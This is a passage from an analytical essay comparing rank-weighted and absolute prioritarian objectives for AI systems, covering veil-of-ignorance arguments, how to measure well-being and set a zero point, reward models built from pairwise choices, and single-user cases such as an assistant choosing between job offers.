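The other argument, from Buchak's 2017 paper, uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose how to arrange their society without knowing their own position in it. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Buchak assumes that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person and that everyone agrees on how good each position is, so a policy amounts to a gamble. In her example, Policy X leaves 20% of people scraping by at a utility of 1, 50% in dull but adequate jobs at 4, 29% wealthy at 6 and 1% very wealthy at 7. Policy Y gives everyone 4.

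Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected utility and narrowly prefers X, at 4.01 to 4. Rawls thought the chooser couldn't assign probabilities at all and should look only at the worst outcome, which favours Y by 4 to 1. Buchak's chooser maximises risk-weighted expected utility. She starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², Policy X is worth

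1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10

and she chooses Y. This is the layered calculation again, with chances in place of fractions of the population, so whatever risk function the chooser uses becomes the importance function for society.

People's attitudes to risk differ, and Buchak thinks many of them are rational. With r(p) = √p, which favours long shots, X is worth 4.88. To pick out one function, she considers how people take risks for others. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. If the two injuries are equally likely, he could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know he would take the risk. Knowing that most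 people would choose heat isn't enough if a sizable minority wouldn't. But if you were choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream for him and didn't know which he liked, the majority's taste would be a good guide.

Her Risk Principle generalises from this case. Under it, when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. The attitude of someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident, for instance, is not reasonable. Behind the veil, the principle sets I(p), for each p, to the lowest value that any reasonable risk function takes at p.

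Buchak bases the principle on what we owe to people who turn out to be unlucky. Anyone who would have done better under a different choice can ask for a justification, and those who end up badly off can demand a stronger one. Because the better off can also ask for one, she does not go as far as maximin. They might accept losing 20 points so that the worse off gain 10, but not losing 2,000 for the same gain.

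Eric Nord, whose study Buchak cites, found that people judging health outcomes gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, although most of them were less cautious than that about their own risks. Buchak's theory also accounts for this difference. On her view, a policy for everyone must use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, even though individuals may take whatever risks they like with their own lives.

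The argument is weakest where it moves from caution to rank weighting. Suppose that in the shoulder case intense pain has a utility of 0, moderate pain 3, mild pain 5 and relief 10. Heat then has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. With rank weighting and r(p) = p², ice scores higher, 3.5 against 2.5. But averaging the square roots of the utilities also favours ice, by about 1.98 to 1.58, and someone who used that rule behind the veil would arrive at an absolute prioritarian objective. The case therefore supports being careful with other people's lives, which both families of objective can express.

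The choice between the families depends on the premise that a rational chooser maximises risk-weighted expected utility. That theory violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that a possibility with the same outcome under both options shouldn't affect the choice. Buchak herself points out that the sure-thing principle is the counterpart of separability for gambles, so anyone who finds separability compelling for people is likely to reject the premise. The veil argument has most force for those who already accept rank-dependent attitudes to risk, and even they must deal with Jacob Nebel's results on what happens when the outcomes themselves are uncertain.

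### How much can the chooser know?

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the assumption of equal chances. The chooser learns nothing about her prospects from having an equal chance of being each person unless she also knows how many people will hold each position. If a society has three classes, at levels 1, 4 and 6, then with r(p) = p² it scores 3.64 when the classes contain, from bottom to top, 20%, 20% and 60% of the population, and 1.56 when they contain 60%, 20% and 20%. Maximin gives 1 in both cases, and the chooser can apply it without knowing the size of each class.

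Those numbers depend on which principle the society adopts. Weithman argues that to predict the classes average utilitarianism would produce, the chooser would have to know what wages would fill every necessary job. Those wages depend on how people value leisure and how prone they are to envy. He conjectures that nobody could know all this, but admits he can't prove it.

Buchak had anticipated the point in a 2023 article. She imagined discovering a law of human behaviour by which a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. She argued that the veil need not hide this law, because knowing it wouldn't tempt anyone to favour herself. Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides impartiality. Any such law would hold only under particular markets, technologies and customs, some of which may be unjust. If employers' bargaining power helps determine the size of the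 lower class, a principle that takes class sizes as given can't be used to criticise that power.

Weithman directs this objection at Rawls's question of what principles should govern a society's basic institutions. He grants that rationing scarce medical resources almost certainly requires facts about the particular society, and that Buchak's framework may suit such problems. A hospital that sets an objective for an appointment system faces a problem of this kind. It knows roughly how many patients are in each group, and it isn't trying to derive the first principles of justice. The objection would matter more for a system with enough influence over wages and jobs to shape the classes themselves.

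### What people choose for an AI assistant

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggested choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance, and predicted that the choosers would move towards "egalitarian or prioritarian principles". *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five online studies with 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees for a reward in a group with three bots, which participants in most of the studies believed were human. Some positions in the group yielded far more trees than others.

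Before the harvest, each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, either to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richest positions. One group chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position, and a control group chose knowing it. The table shows how much the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

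| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

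An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into about 72% to 28%. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and they show a moderate effect.

Weidinger and colleagues then moved participants to new positions, where some stood to gain by switching principles, and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs. So the veil made people more likely to keep their choice only when they had chosen to help the worse off.

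The researchers attribute the results to fairness rather than caution. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, when "fair" is a natural word to justify a choice. The effect also persisted in study 4, where participants knew there were no other people to be fair to, and fairness does not easily explain that. The study 1 figures don't count against Buchak either, because the chooser in her account sets aside their own attitude to risk. The effect did not appear in study 5, which suggests that it depends partly on describing some players as disadvantaged, although a study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the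 researchers noted that they had tested only a harvesting scenario and that the results might vary across regions and cultures.

These experiments can't distinguish support for relative priority from support for absolute priority. Participants chose between only two principles, and the most disadvantaged players had both the lowest rank and the lowest expected harvest, so a relative prioritarian, an absolute prioritarian and a follower of maximin could all have chosen to help them. Earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, found support for mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and otherwise aim for a high total. A fixed minimum depends on people's absolute level, so that result, if anything, counts against pure rank weighting.

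A better test would change people's ranks without changing their harvests. Suppose one player expects 10 trees and another 30, and the assistant can give the first 4 more or the second 10 more. If the other two players expect 15 and 20, then under the four-person Gini weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, helping the poorer player adds 28 to the weighted total and helping the richer one adds 10. If the other two expect 50 and 60, helping the poorer player still adds 28, but helping the richer one adds 50. Only someone who weights by rank would switch from helping the poorer player to helping the richer one. If trees are treated as utility, an absolute prioritarian would help the same player both times, and a follower of maximin would always help the poorer one.

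## Does the objective need a zero point for well-being?

In that test, trees stand in for utility. Trees have an obvious zero and unit, but well-being does not. A well-being scale, like a temperature scale, can use different zero points and units. If changing the scale changes which policy scores highest under an objective, the designer has to justify the scale as well as the objective.

Suppose a service can run policy A, which gives its two users 1 and 9 points, or policy B, which gives them 4 and 5. With a square-root transform, A scores 1 + 3 = 4 and B scores 2 + 2.24 = 4.24, so B wins. But these points may measure only what the service adds, and each user's life may already contain 100 points from elsewhere. Measured over whole lives, A gives (101, 109) and scores 20.49, while B gives (104, 105) and scores 20.44. A now wins, although the service's effects have not changed. The square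 root is nearly linear above 100, so the ranking depends mostly on total points, and A has one more. Adding only four points to each user is enough to reverse the original choice.

With rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4, B scores 4.25 against 3 for the service alone and 104.25 against 103 for whole lives, so it comes out ahead on both scales. Because the weights sum to one, adding 100 to everyone's utility adds 100 to every score. Multiplying every utility by 10 multiplies every score by 10. Neither change affects the order of the options.

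### Power and exponential transforms

The square root belongs to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

v(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a positive number that sets the strength of priority, and the logarithm replaces the formula when γ = 1. Multiplying everyone's utility by b multiplies every term by b^(1−γ), or adds the same constant to every term in the logarithmic case. Buchak notes that the Atkinson objective therefore ranks outcomes the same way after this change, but that it needs a meaningful zero. It needs one because its exchange rates between people depend on ratios of utility. If one person is at w and a better-off person is at u, a point for the first is worth (u/w)^γ points for the second. Under the square root, a point counts double when it goes to someone a quarter as well off. Such ratios have no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero, which is why 10°C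 is not half as hot as 20°C.

Power transforms also cause problems with negative utilities, where the square root and the logarithm have no real value. Mirroring the square root below zero, so that −9 becomes −3, makes the curve convex there. The outcome (−1, −9) then scores −4 and (−5, −5) scores −4.47, so the objective ranks the unequal outcome higher. When γ is 1 or more, v also falls without limit as utility approaches zero, so one person near zero can outweigh any number of others.

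Exponential transforms, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, avoid both problems:

v(u) = −e^(−βu)

Adding c to everyone's utility multiplies every term by e^(−βc), which does not change the ranking, and the objective also works with negative utilities. The exchange rate between two people is e raised to the power of β times the gap between their utilities, so it does not depend on where zero is set. Changing the unit, however, can change the ranking. With β = 1, A scores −0.368 and B scores −0.025, so B ranks higher. If the designer divides every utility by 100 and keeps β the same, A scores −1.904 and B scores −1.912, so A ranks higher.

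Buchak's claim that absolute prioritarianism needs a zero is therefore too broad, since it applies to power transforms and logarithms but not to the exponential. She does add in a note that different transforms need different information. To set β, a designer has to decide how far ahead of another person someone must be for a point of well-being to count half as much. That lead is about 0.69/β points, or 69 points when β = 0.01. The designer can describe it as a benefit of known size, such as the cure of a particular illness, without saying how well off anyone is. But an exponential objective gives a person at −60 the same priority over a person at −50 as it gives a person at 50 over a person at 60. This will disappoint anyone drawn to absolute priority because agony is urgent in itself.

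No objective that sums a strictly concave transform of utility keeps the same ranking both when every utility is multiplied by a positive constant and when a constant is added to every utility. Its exchange rate between two people would have to depend only on the ratio of their utilities and also only on the gap between them. Since people whose utilities are in a ratio of two to one can be any distance apart, every gap would have to give the same exchange rate, which is true only of the utilitarian sum. This argument doesn't apply to rank-weighted objectives because their exchange rates also depend on other people's positions, which is also why they aren't separable.

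| Objective | Same constant added to everyone | Everyone multiplied by the same positive number | Different constants for different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Ranking stays | Ranking stays | Ranking stays |
| Power or logarithm | Can change | Ranking stays | Can change |
| Exponential | Ranking stays | Can change | Can change |
| Rank-weighted | Ranking stays | Ranking stays | Can change |

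### What rank weights still need

The last column matters when people's lives differ outside the service. Suppose the first user has 10 more points from elsewhere than the second. Adding 10 to only the first user's utilities turns A into (11, 9) and B into (14, 5). The rank-weighted scores are now 9.5 and 7.25, so the choice flips from B to A. The utilitarian totals go from 10 and 9 to 20 and 19, so A stays one point ahead. A rank-weighted objective needs each person's starting point to sort people, whereas a utilitarian can ignore starting points because they cancel when comparing policies. As Buchak says, a rank-weighted objective requires comparisons between people but no zero point.

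Knowing who is worse off in each outcome isn't quite enough to rank the outcomes. With the same weights, (4, 8) beats (9, 3) by 5 to 4.5. If the first person's well-being is reduced by 2 in both outcomes, (2, 8) loses to (7, 3) by 3.5 to 4, though the same person is worse off in each. The reduction lowers the score more in the outcome where the first person is worse off, because their weight is larger there.

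Such an error in one person's level can change the margin between two outcomes by at most the error times the difference between the largest and smallest weights, because each point of error moves each outcome's score by at least the smallest weight and at most the largest. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the limit is half the error, so B's original lead of 1.25 is safe if the first user's level is wrong by less than 2.5 points. The choice actually flips at 3.5 points. A designer with rough estimates of people's levels can use this limit to find the decisions that depend on those estimates.

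All these objectives also need a common unit. If the second user's utilities were measured in units twice as large, 9 and 5 would become 4.5 and 2.5. The utilitarian totals would then be 5.5 for A and 6.5 for B, so even the utilitarian choice would change from A to B.

### Can a ranking reveal the transform?

A good zero point would not resolve the earlier objection, raised by the philosophers John Broome and David McCarthy, that a ranking of distributions is not enough to separate the transform from the utility scale. A utilitarian who measured the same lives in square roots would write A as (1, 3) and B as (2, 2.24), and would rank every pair of outcomes the same way as the square-root prioritarian. They would disagree only about the size of benefits, such as whether rising from 4 to 9 on the original scale is a larger benefit than rising from 1 to 4.

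Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give a mathematical version of this ambiguity. They consider three ways of combining the utilities of people who maximise expected utility. The first adds the utilities as they stand. The second, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities to the same range before adding them. The third, the Nash welfare function, multiplies the utilities. They show that all three are utilitarian sums that differ only in the unit of measurement. But multiplying utilities is equivalent to adding the logarithms of the utilities, so the Nash function is utilitarian in their terms and absolute prioritarian in Parfit's.

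The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that utility must be measured independently of the moral ranking. It comes from Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has defended absolute prioritarianism at length, and it assumes that there is one independent measure.

McCarthy argues in *The Priority View* that there may be at least two measures of well-being. The "natural" measure comes from judgements about the sizes of differences, such as that someone prefers $1 to nothing more strongly than $11 to $10. The von Neumann-Morgenstern measure comes from choices between gambles, and assigns numbers so that the better gamble always has the higher expected value. McCarthy cites evidence that the two measures differ. Suppose someone is indifferent between a life at 25 on the natural measure and an even chance of lives at 0 and 100, and that all their other choices fit the same pattern.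 Their gamble measure is then the square root of the natural one (the square roots of 0, 25 and 100 are 0, 5 and 10, and 5 is halfway between 0 and 10). A policy that maximises the sum of such gamble utilities is utilitarian if well-being is measured by gambles, but prioritarian if it is measured on the natural scale.

McCarthy points out that Parfit assumed the natural measure in his lecture and essentially switched to the gamble measure in 2012. He concludes that it is "deeply unclear" whether it is better to give a unit of well-being to the worse off of two people, because writers who trust their intuitions about this haven't noticed that the unit is ambiguous. Broome went further and held that the principle that this is better is false, more or less as a matter of meaning, within an otherwise prioritarian theory.

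This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to show that utilitarianism is false, and a smaller one for a designer. If outcomes are certain, the designer only needs the combined curve v(u), and can estimate it from people's judgements about distributions without separating the transform v from the utility u. But a designer who takes v from one source and u from another can count the same curvature twice, for instance by applying a transform calibrated on life satisfaction to utilities inferred from gambles.

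Buchak holds that rank-weighted objectives avoid the identification problem because a ranking of distributions reveals the weights and the utilities separately. She is right about the weights, because the ranking violates separability on every utility scale, so no relabelling of utilities turns it into a utilitarian sum. But a ranking can't show whether the utilities have also been transformed. A rank-weighted average of the square roots of utilities is a pure rank-weighted average if those square roots are taken as the utilities. The choice of measure can change decisions. With weights of 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the better-off, (1, 16) scores 4.75 and (4, 5) scores 4.25. If the same weights are applied to square roots, (1, 16) scores 1.75 and (4, 5) scores 2.06.

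Adler also proposes a zero. As Buchak describes it, he assigns zero to non-existence and derives utilities from preferences among lotteries over whole life-histories, including other people's. These preferences fix the relative sizes of differences in utility. Buchak objects that this makes a theory about distribution depend on a framework for risk. The proposal also fits badly with power transforms, because lives worse than non-existence get negative utilities. The objective then can't score outcomes that contain these lives, though the people living them may have the strongest claim to help. The proposal also requires information about whole lives, which a service with data only on its own effects doesn't have.

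### What pairwise choices can measure

Most language-model developers have much less to go on. Their usual stand-in for utility is a reward model, a model trained on people's choices between outputs that gives each output a number. The standard method, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, uses the Bradley-Terry model. Each response i has a strength pᵢ, and the probability that a person picks i over j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of i gives

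P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability the same, so the choices are consistent with any zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, and warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. A trained network does produce definite numbers, but the comparisons do not help set their overall level.

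The formula does fix a unit, which reflects how consistently people choose. A gap of one point between two rewards means a person picks the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means 88%. Suppose two users would benefit equally from the better of two responses, but a careful user picks it 88% of the time and a distracted one 62%. Their fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5, so a sum of rewards gives the careful user four times the weight. If someone always picks the same response, no finite gap fits best, and the fitted gap depends on training details such as a penalty on large rewards.

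How consistently people prefer an improvement is also a poor guide to its importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

Developers who want to respect differences between people sometimes fit a separate model to each user's choices, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does. Each user's rewards then have their own arbitrary constant. Adding 10 to the first user's rewards doesn't change how well the model predicts that user's choices, but it is the change that flipped the rank-weighted choice from B to A. If a developer sorts users by these raw rewards, a user may get top priority only because their model happened to settle at a low level. The constants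 don't affect which option has the highest plain sum, but mismatched units still can.

Pooling everyone's choices loses still more information. Suppose a third of users prefer response y by 4 points, and the rest prefer the alternative by 1.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices split almost exactly in half, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though total reward is higher for y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this ambiguity arises whenever the relationship between reward gaps and choice probabilities is not linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two user types, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward unless it has information about who made each choice.

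### Normalising each user's rewards

Standardizing each user's rewards is one possible repair, but the results of a rank-weighted objective then depend heavily on the convention chosen. Options include subtracting the user's mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes subtracting a mean and fixing the reward of a reference action as conventions for anchoring a scale that the data leave ambiguous.

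Suppose Ann's utility is 10 under policy P and 14 under policy Q, and Bob's is 104 under P and 100 under Q. These utilities are fully comparable, and the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

| Scale | Ann (P, Q) | Bob (P, Q) | Score of P | Score of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable utilities | 10, 14 | 104, 100 | 33.5 | 35.5 | Q |
| Each person's mean set to 0 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | −1 | −1 | Tie |
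| Each person's range set to 0–1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| Policy P set to 0 | 0, 4 | 0, −4 | 0 | −2 | P |

Ann is far worse off than Bob, so the objective should favour Q. Subtracting each person's mean makes them equally well off on average, which removes Ann's priority. Setting each person's well-being under P to zero is worse, because the objective then gives priority to whoever gains least relative to P, and that is Bob, who is still at 100 after his loss. Protecting people from losses may be a reasonable goal, but it differs from giving priority to the worse off.

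Stretching to a 0–1 range also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Adding a policy R that would leave Ann at −6 and Bob at 102 raises Ann's scores under P and Q to 0.8 and 1, simply because R is terrible for her. Bob's scores stay at 1 and 0, so P now beats Q by 0.85 to 0.25.

Normalising stops a user with a large scale from dominating a sum, which is useful if everyone has about the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, it shrinks a life-changing benefit to the size of a trivial one. The method suits cases where levels don't matter. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, standardises Bradley-Terry scores within groups of attempts at the same coding task, so that the training signal depends only on relative position within the group. The scores have no shared meaning across tasks. Normalising each user's scores, however, removes the information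 that a rank-weighted objective needs to sort users by well-being.

### Finding a common scale

Recent work on comparing people's rewards has made more progress on units than on levels. Caradonna and Raines define a common unit using something that can be added to any outcome, such as a quantity of a good. If each extra unit of the good raises everyone's utility by one point, whatever they already have, then a one-point gain means the same for each person. Such a good may not exist for a given set of preferences. When it does, it fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it supports comparisons of gains and losses but not of levels. They do not claim that the numbers measure how people feel.

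Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 prompts and pairs of responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error about 56% smaller than that of a model trained on plain choices. But the amounts again measure differences between responses, and a dollar is usually worth more to a poorer person. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's answers by their standard deviation, which reduces that problem but assumes that everyone's stakes are similar. This matters less for their purpose because they aim to recover a single developer's preferences, not to weigh one person's interests against another's.

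Halpern and colleagues report a more hopeful result, that two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of types of people under certain structural conditions. A developer can then optimise any welfare function. One comparison per person cannot show whether an egalitarian objective should prefer a response that gives everyone 2 points or one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two-comparison result depends heavily on its conditions. In the paper's linear models, a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, so a response with every feature at zero gives everyone a reward of zero. That common level follows from the form of the model, and further choices by the same people would not test it.

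Some objectives don't require comparing different people's levels of well-being. For example, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) maximises total utility subject to limits such as a bound on harm to any individual or group. This objective needs no such comparison if harm means a loss from a person's own starting point.

A designer who wants priority for the worse off can also use information outside the preference data, such as income or the severity of an illness, to judge who is worse off and set the weights in advance. If Ann's weight is 3/4 and Bob's is 1/4 whatever their rewards, the mean-centred numbers in the table give P a score of −1 and Q a score of 1. The two-point margin is the same as with fully comparable utilities, because each person's arbitrary constant cancels when the weights are fixed. This method still requires a common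 unit. Since the weights do not change if a policy changes who is worse off, it suits decisions whose effects are small compared with the gaps between people.

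## Does the objective respect what is best for a single person?

A system with only one user does not need a common scale for comparing people's well-being. But the objection that a transform can conflict with a lone person's own interests still applies.

### One patient and many

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) bases this objection on a pair of medical cases, which *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (Algander and Reisner, 2016) restates. A healthy young adult learns that she will soon develop one of two equally likely impairments. The slight one would make it difficult to walk more than 2 km. The very severe one would leave her bedridden unless others helped her to sit up and moved her in a wheelchair. She has to choose a treatment before she knows which impairment she will get. Treatment A works only on the very severe impairment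 and would let her sit up unaided all day, though she would still need help to move about. Treatment B works only on the slight impairment and would cure it.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments. If those preferences are a good guide to well-being, the treatments have equal expected benefits, and a stranger choosing for her may pick either. Now suppose half of a group will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and only one of the treatments is available for the group. Respondents then prefer A, which helps the worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve attribute the shift to a unity that a single person has and a group lacks. The chance of a gain compensates a single person for the risk of a loss, but in a group one person bears the loss and another gets the gain.

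The table compares the two families in a case where the untreated impairments leave people at 20 and 80, and each treatment adds 20 points where it works. The figures for the single patient are averages over the two possible outcomes, and those for the group assume two equal halves with rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

| Case and objective | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, square-root transform | 7.63 | 7.24 |
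| Group, square-root transform (average) | 7.63 | 7.24 |
| One patient, rank weights | 60 | 60 |
| Group, rank weights | 50 | 40 |

The square-root scores are the same in both cases because averaging over two equally likely futures is the same sum as averaging over two halves of a group. An absolute objective that favours A for the group must therefore also favour A for the single patient. Rank weights reproduce the survey pattern.

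These scores are ex post, meaning they apply the objective to each possible outcome and then take the expectation. An ex ante objective first takes each person's expected utility and then applies the transform or the weights.

### A cautious assistant

Buchak uses a simpler version of the argument, which she credits to Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the measure of utility* (2013). Ann is the only person affected, and she is indifferent between 200 for sure and a fair coin flip for 100 or 300. With the transform from Buchak's running example, the sure option scores 190 and the flip scores (100 + 250)/2 = 175. An ex post absolute objective therefore ranks the sure option higher, even if a small bonus makes the flip better for Ann. With a logarithmic transform, the flip would rank higher only if the bonus added more than about 24 points to each outcome.

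Suppose an assistant is choosing between two job offers for Ann. The steady job would give her a utility of 200. The start-up is equally likely to give her 120 or 320, an average of 220. An assistant with a logarithmic objective picks the steady job, which lowers Ann's expected utility by 20 and benefits nobody else. Her aversion to losing money can't justify this choice, because her utilities already account for it.

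The size of the distortion depends on what the utilities cover. If Ann's life contains another 10,000 points from elsewhere and the assistant applies the logarithm to the total, a bonus of about half a point is enough to make it choose the original coin flip. But if it applies the logarithm to each decision separately, the losses accumulate. Over a hundred independent choices like the one between the jobs, always choosing the safe option gives Ann 20,000 points in total. Always choosing the risky one gives her 22,000 on average and leaves her better off about 97% of the time. A developer who applies a transform to the reward for each task would make the assistant cautious in this second way.

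Buchak's Risk Principle also recommends caution on other people's behalf, but only when we don't know their attitude to risk. If Ann tells the assistant that she would take the start-up job, that reason for caution disappears. But the transform makes the assistant just as cautious whether or not it knows her attitude to risk.

### Alone and in company

If Ann is the only person, she has a rank weight of one in every outcome, so an option's expected score is her expected utility. The sure 200 and the coin flip tie, and adding any bonus to the flip makes it better. The same holds for a group whose members are equally well off in every outcome.

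The agreement assumes that expected utility determines which gambles are better for Ann. Buchak thinks people can rationally be more cautious than that. If Ann weights chances by r(p) = p², the flip is worth only 100 + 0.5² × 200 = 150 to her, and an assistant that uses plain expected utility will take too much risk on her behalf. It has to weight chances as she does to match her ranking.

The ordinary case is different because other people exist. Suppose Bob has a fixed utility that Ann's choice can't affect, and the weights are still 3/4 and 1/4. If Bob is at 200, the sure option leaves both of them at 200 and scores 200. The flip scores 125 if Ann gets 100 and 225 if she gets 300, for an average of 175, so the distortion returns. If Bob is at 400, both options score 250 and the distortion disappears.

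| Bob's utility | Sure 200 for Ann | Coin flip for Ann | Penalty on the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 150 | 162.5 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 175 | 25 |
| 250 | 212.5 | 200 | 12.5 |
| 400 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

With Bob at 50 or 400, Ann has the same rank however the coin lands, so her gains and losses have the same weight. With Bob at 200, her losses have a weight of 3/4 and her gains 1/4. The flip would then need a bonus of 50 points to match the sure option, about twice the bonus needed under the logarithm. Because the weights change abruptly when she passes Bob, even a flip for 199 or 201 needs a bonus of half a point.

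When a choice affects only Ann, a rank-weighted objective ranks her prospects as she does, as long as none of her possible outcomes would move her past another person in welfare. If some would, an ex post rank-weighted objective can be more risk-averse than she is, but never less, because the weight on her welfare can only fall as her welfare rises.

In a large population, almost any serious gamble moves a person past many others. Suppose a million people are spread evenly between 0 and 400, and the importance function is I(p) = p². Ann's weight, relative to the average person's, is then twice the fraction of people above her. It is 1.5 at 100, 1 at 200, and 0.5 at 300. If she falls from 200 to 100, she loses 125 weighted points, but if she rises from 200 to 300, she gains only 75. A coin flip between 100 and 300 is therefore no better for her than a sure 176 under this objective, or a sure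 173 under the logarithm. Everyone else's positions affect Ann's gamble in the same way a transform would.

Buchak's claim about a person considered alone is correct. It gives rank weights a clear advantage in an assistant whose objective includes only one user, but a much smaller advantage in a hospital scheduler that scores all its patients together.

### Defending the transform

Algander and Reisner argue that the original objection begs the question. Otsuka and Voorhoeve assume that a stranger may always maximise a lone person's expected utility, which an ex post prioritarian denies. The surveys can't settle the matter, because someone choosing a treatment for herself may be thinking only about her own interests, not about what a stranger ought to do. Algander and Reisner also reject the claim that the importance of benefits shifts between one-person and many-person cases.

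They are right that the assumption is a moral one and needs support. But it is much more plausible for an assistant acting on one user's behalf than for a general theory of value. Giving a benefit to the worse off usually means refusing it to someone else, who can be told why. When the assistant turns down the start-up job, no one else has a claim that could explain Ann's loss to her.

A prioritarian can instead question how the objection measures well-being. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, derives well-being from rational preferences between gambles, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern measure does. On that measure, he finds it highly implausible to act against a person's expected interests, but he allows that this may seem much less implausible on another measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes dropping the Bernoulli axiom, the assumption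 that expected well-being determines how good a prospect is for someone. If the expected square root of well-being determines it instead, the sure 200 is better for Ann than the flip. An absolute objective with a square-root transform then also favours the sure 200, while a rank-weighted objective applied to untransformed well-being does not. This defence works only if the function that determines what is best for Ann has the same curvature as the moral transform, so that morality and prudence agree when she is the only person affected.

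Ex ante prioritarianism removes the disagreement without changing the measure. It applies the transform to Ann's expected utility, which is 200 for both options, so they tie. Adding a bonus to the flip makes it rank higher, because the transform always increases with utility. Algander and Reisner set this version aside because it faces other, arguably more serious, objections. Buchak adds that it still assigns Ann's reasons a different strength than she does. Under Buchak's transform, raising her from 100 to 200 is worth 90 and raising her from 200 to 300 is worth 60. This doesn't affect the ranking of Ann's prospects, but it could affect a system that acts only when the benefit exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 75, the system would give her the first increase but not the second, though both are equally good for her.

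Andrew Williams proposed restricting the transform to cases involving several people, and maximising expected utility when only one person is involved. Buchak objects that this makes the theory less parsimonious. She notes that Williams's proposal is about what one ought to do, and that on a version about goodness, the value of a benefit would have to depend on its recipient's level only when other people are involved. Parfit also suggested a hybrid view, but Buchak reports Otsuka's reply that the coin-flip objection applies to it too.

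Nils Holtug defends factualism, which applies the transform to the utilities that actually result. Taking the flip is right if the coin would land on 300 and wrong if it would land on 100, and Ann would agree in each case. But an assistant has to choose before the coin lands. Training on actual results does not help either, because if a developer rewards each episode with the transformed value of its outcome and maximises the average reward over many episodes, the system learns to maximise expected transformed value, which is the ex post objective again.

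### Counting only the people affected

Defenders of rank weights can answer the problem with Bob by leaving him out. His utility is the same whatever Ann chooses, so the system can score Ann alone, which restores the tie. Buchak's theory allows this because, on her view, an outcome is always better or worse for a particular set of people. One approach she mentions is to choose what is better for a group of only the people involved.

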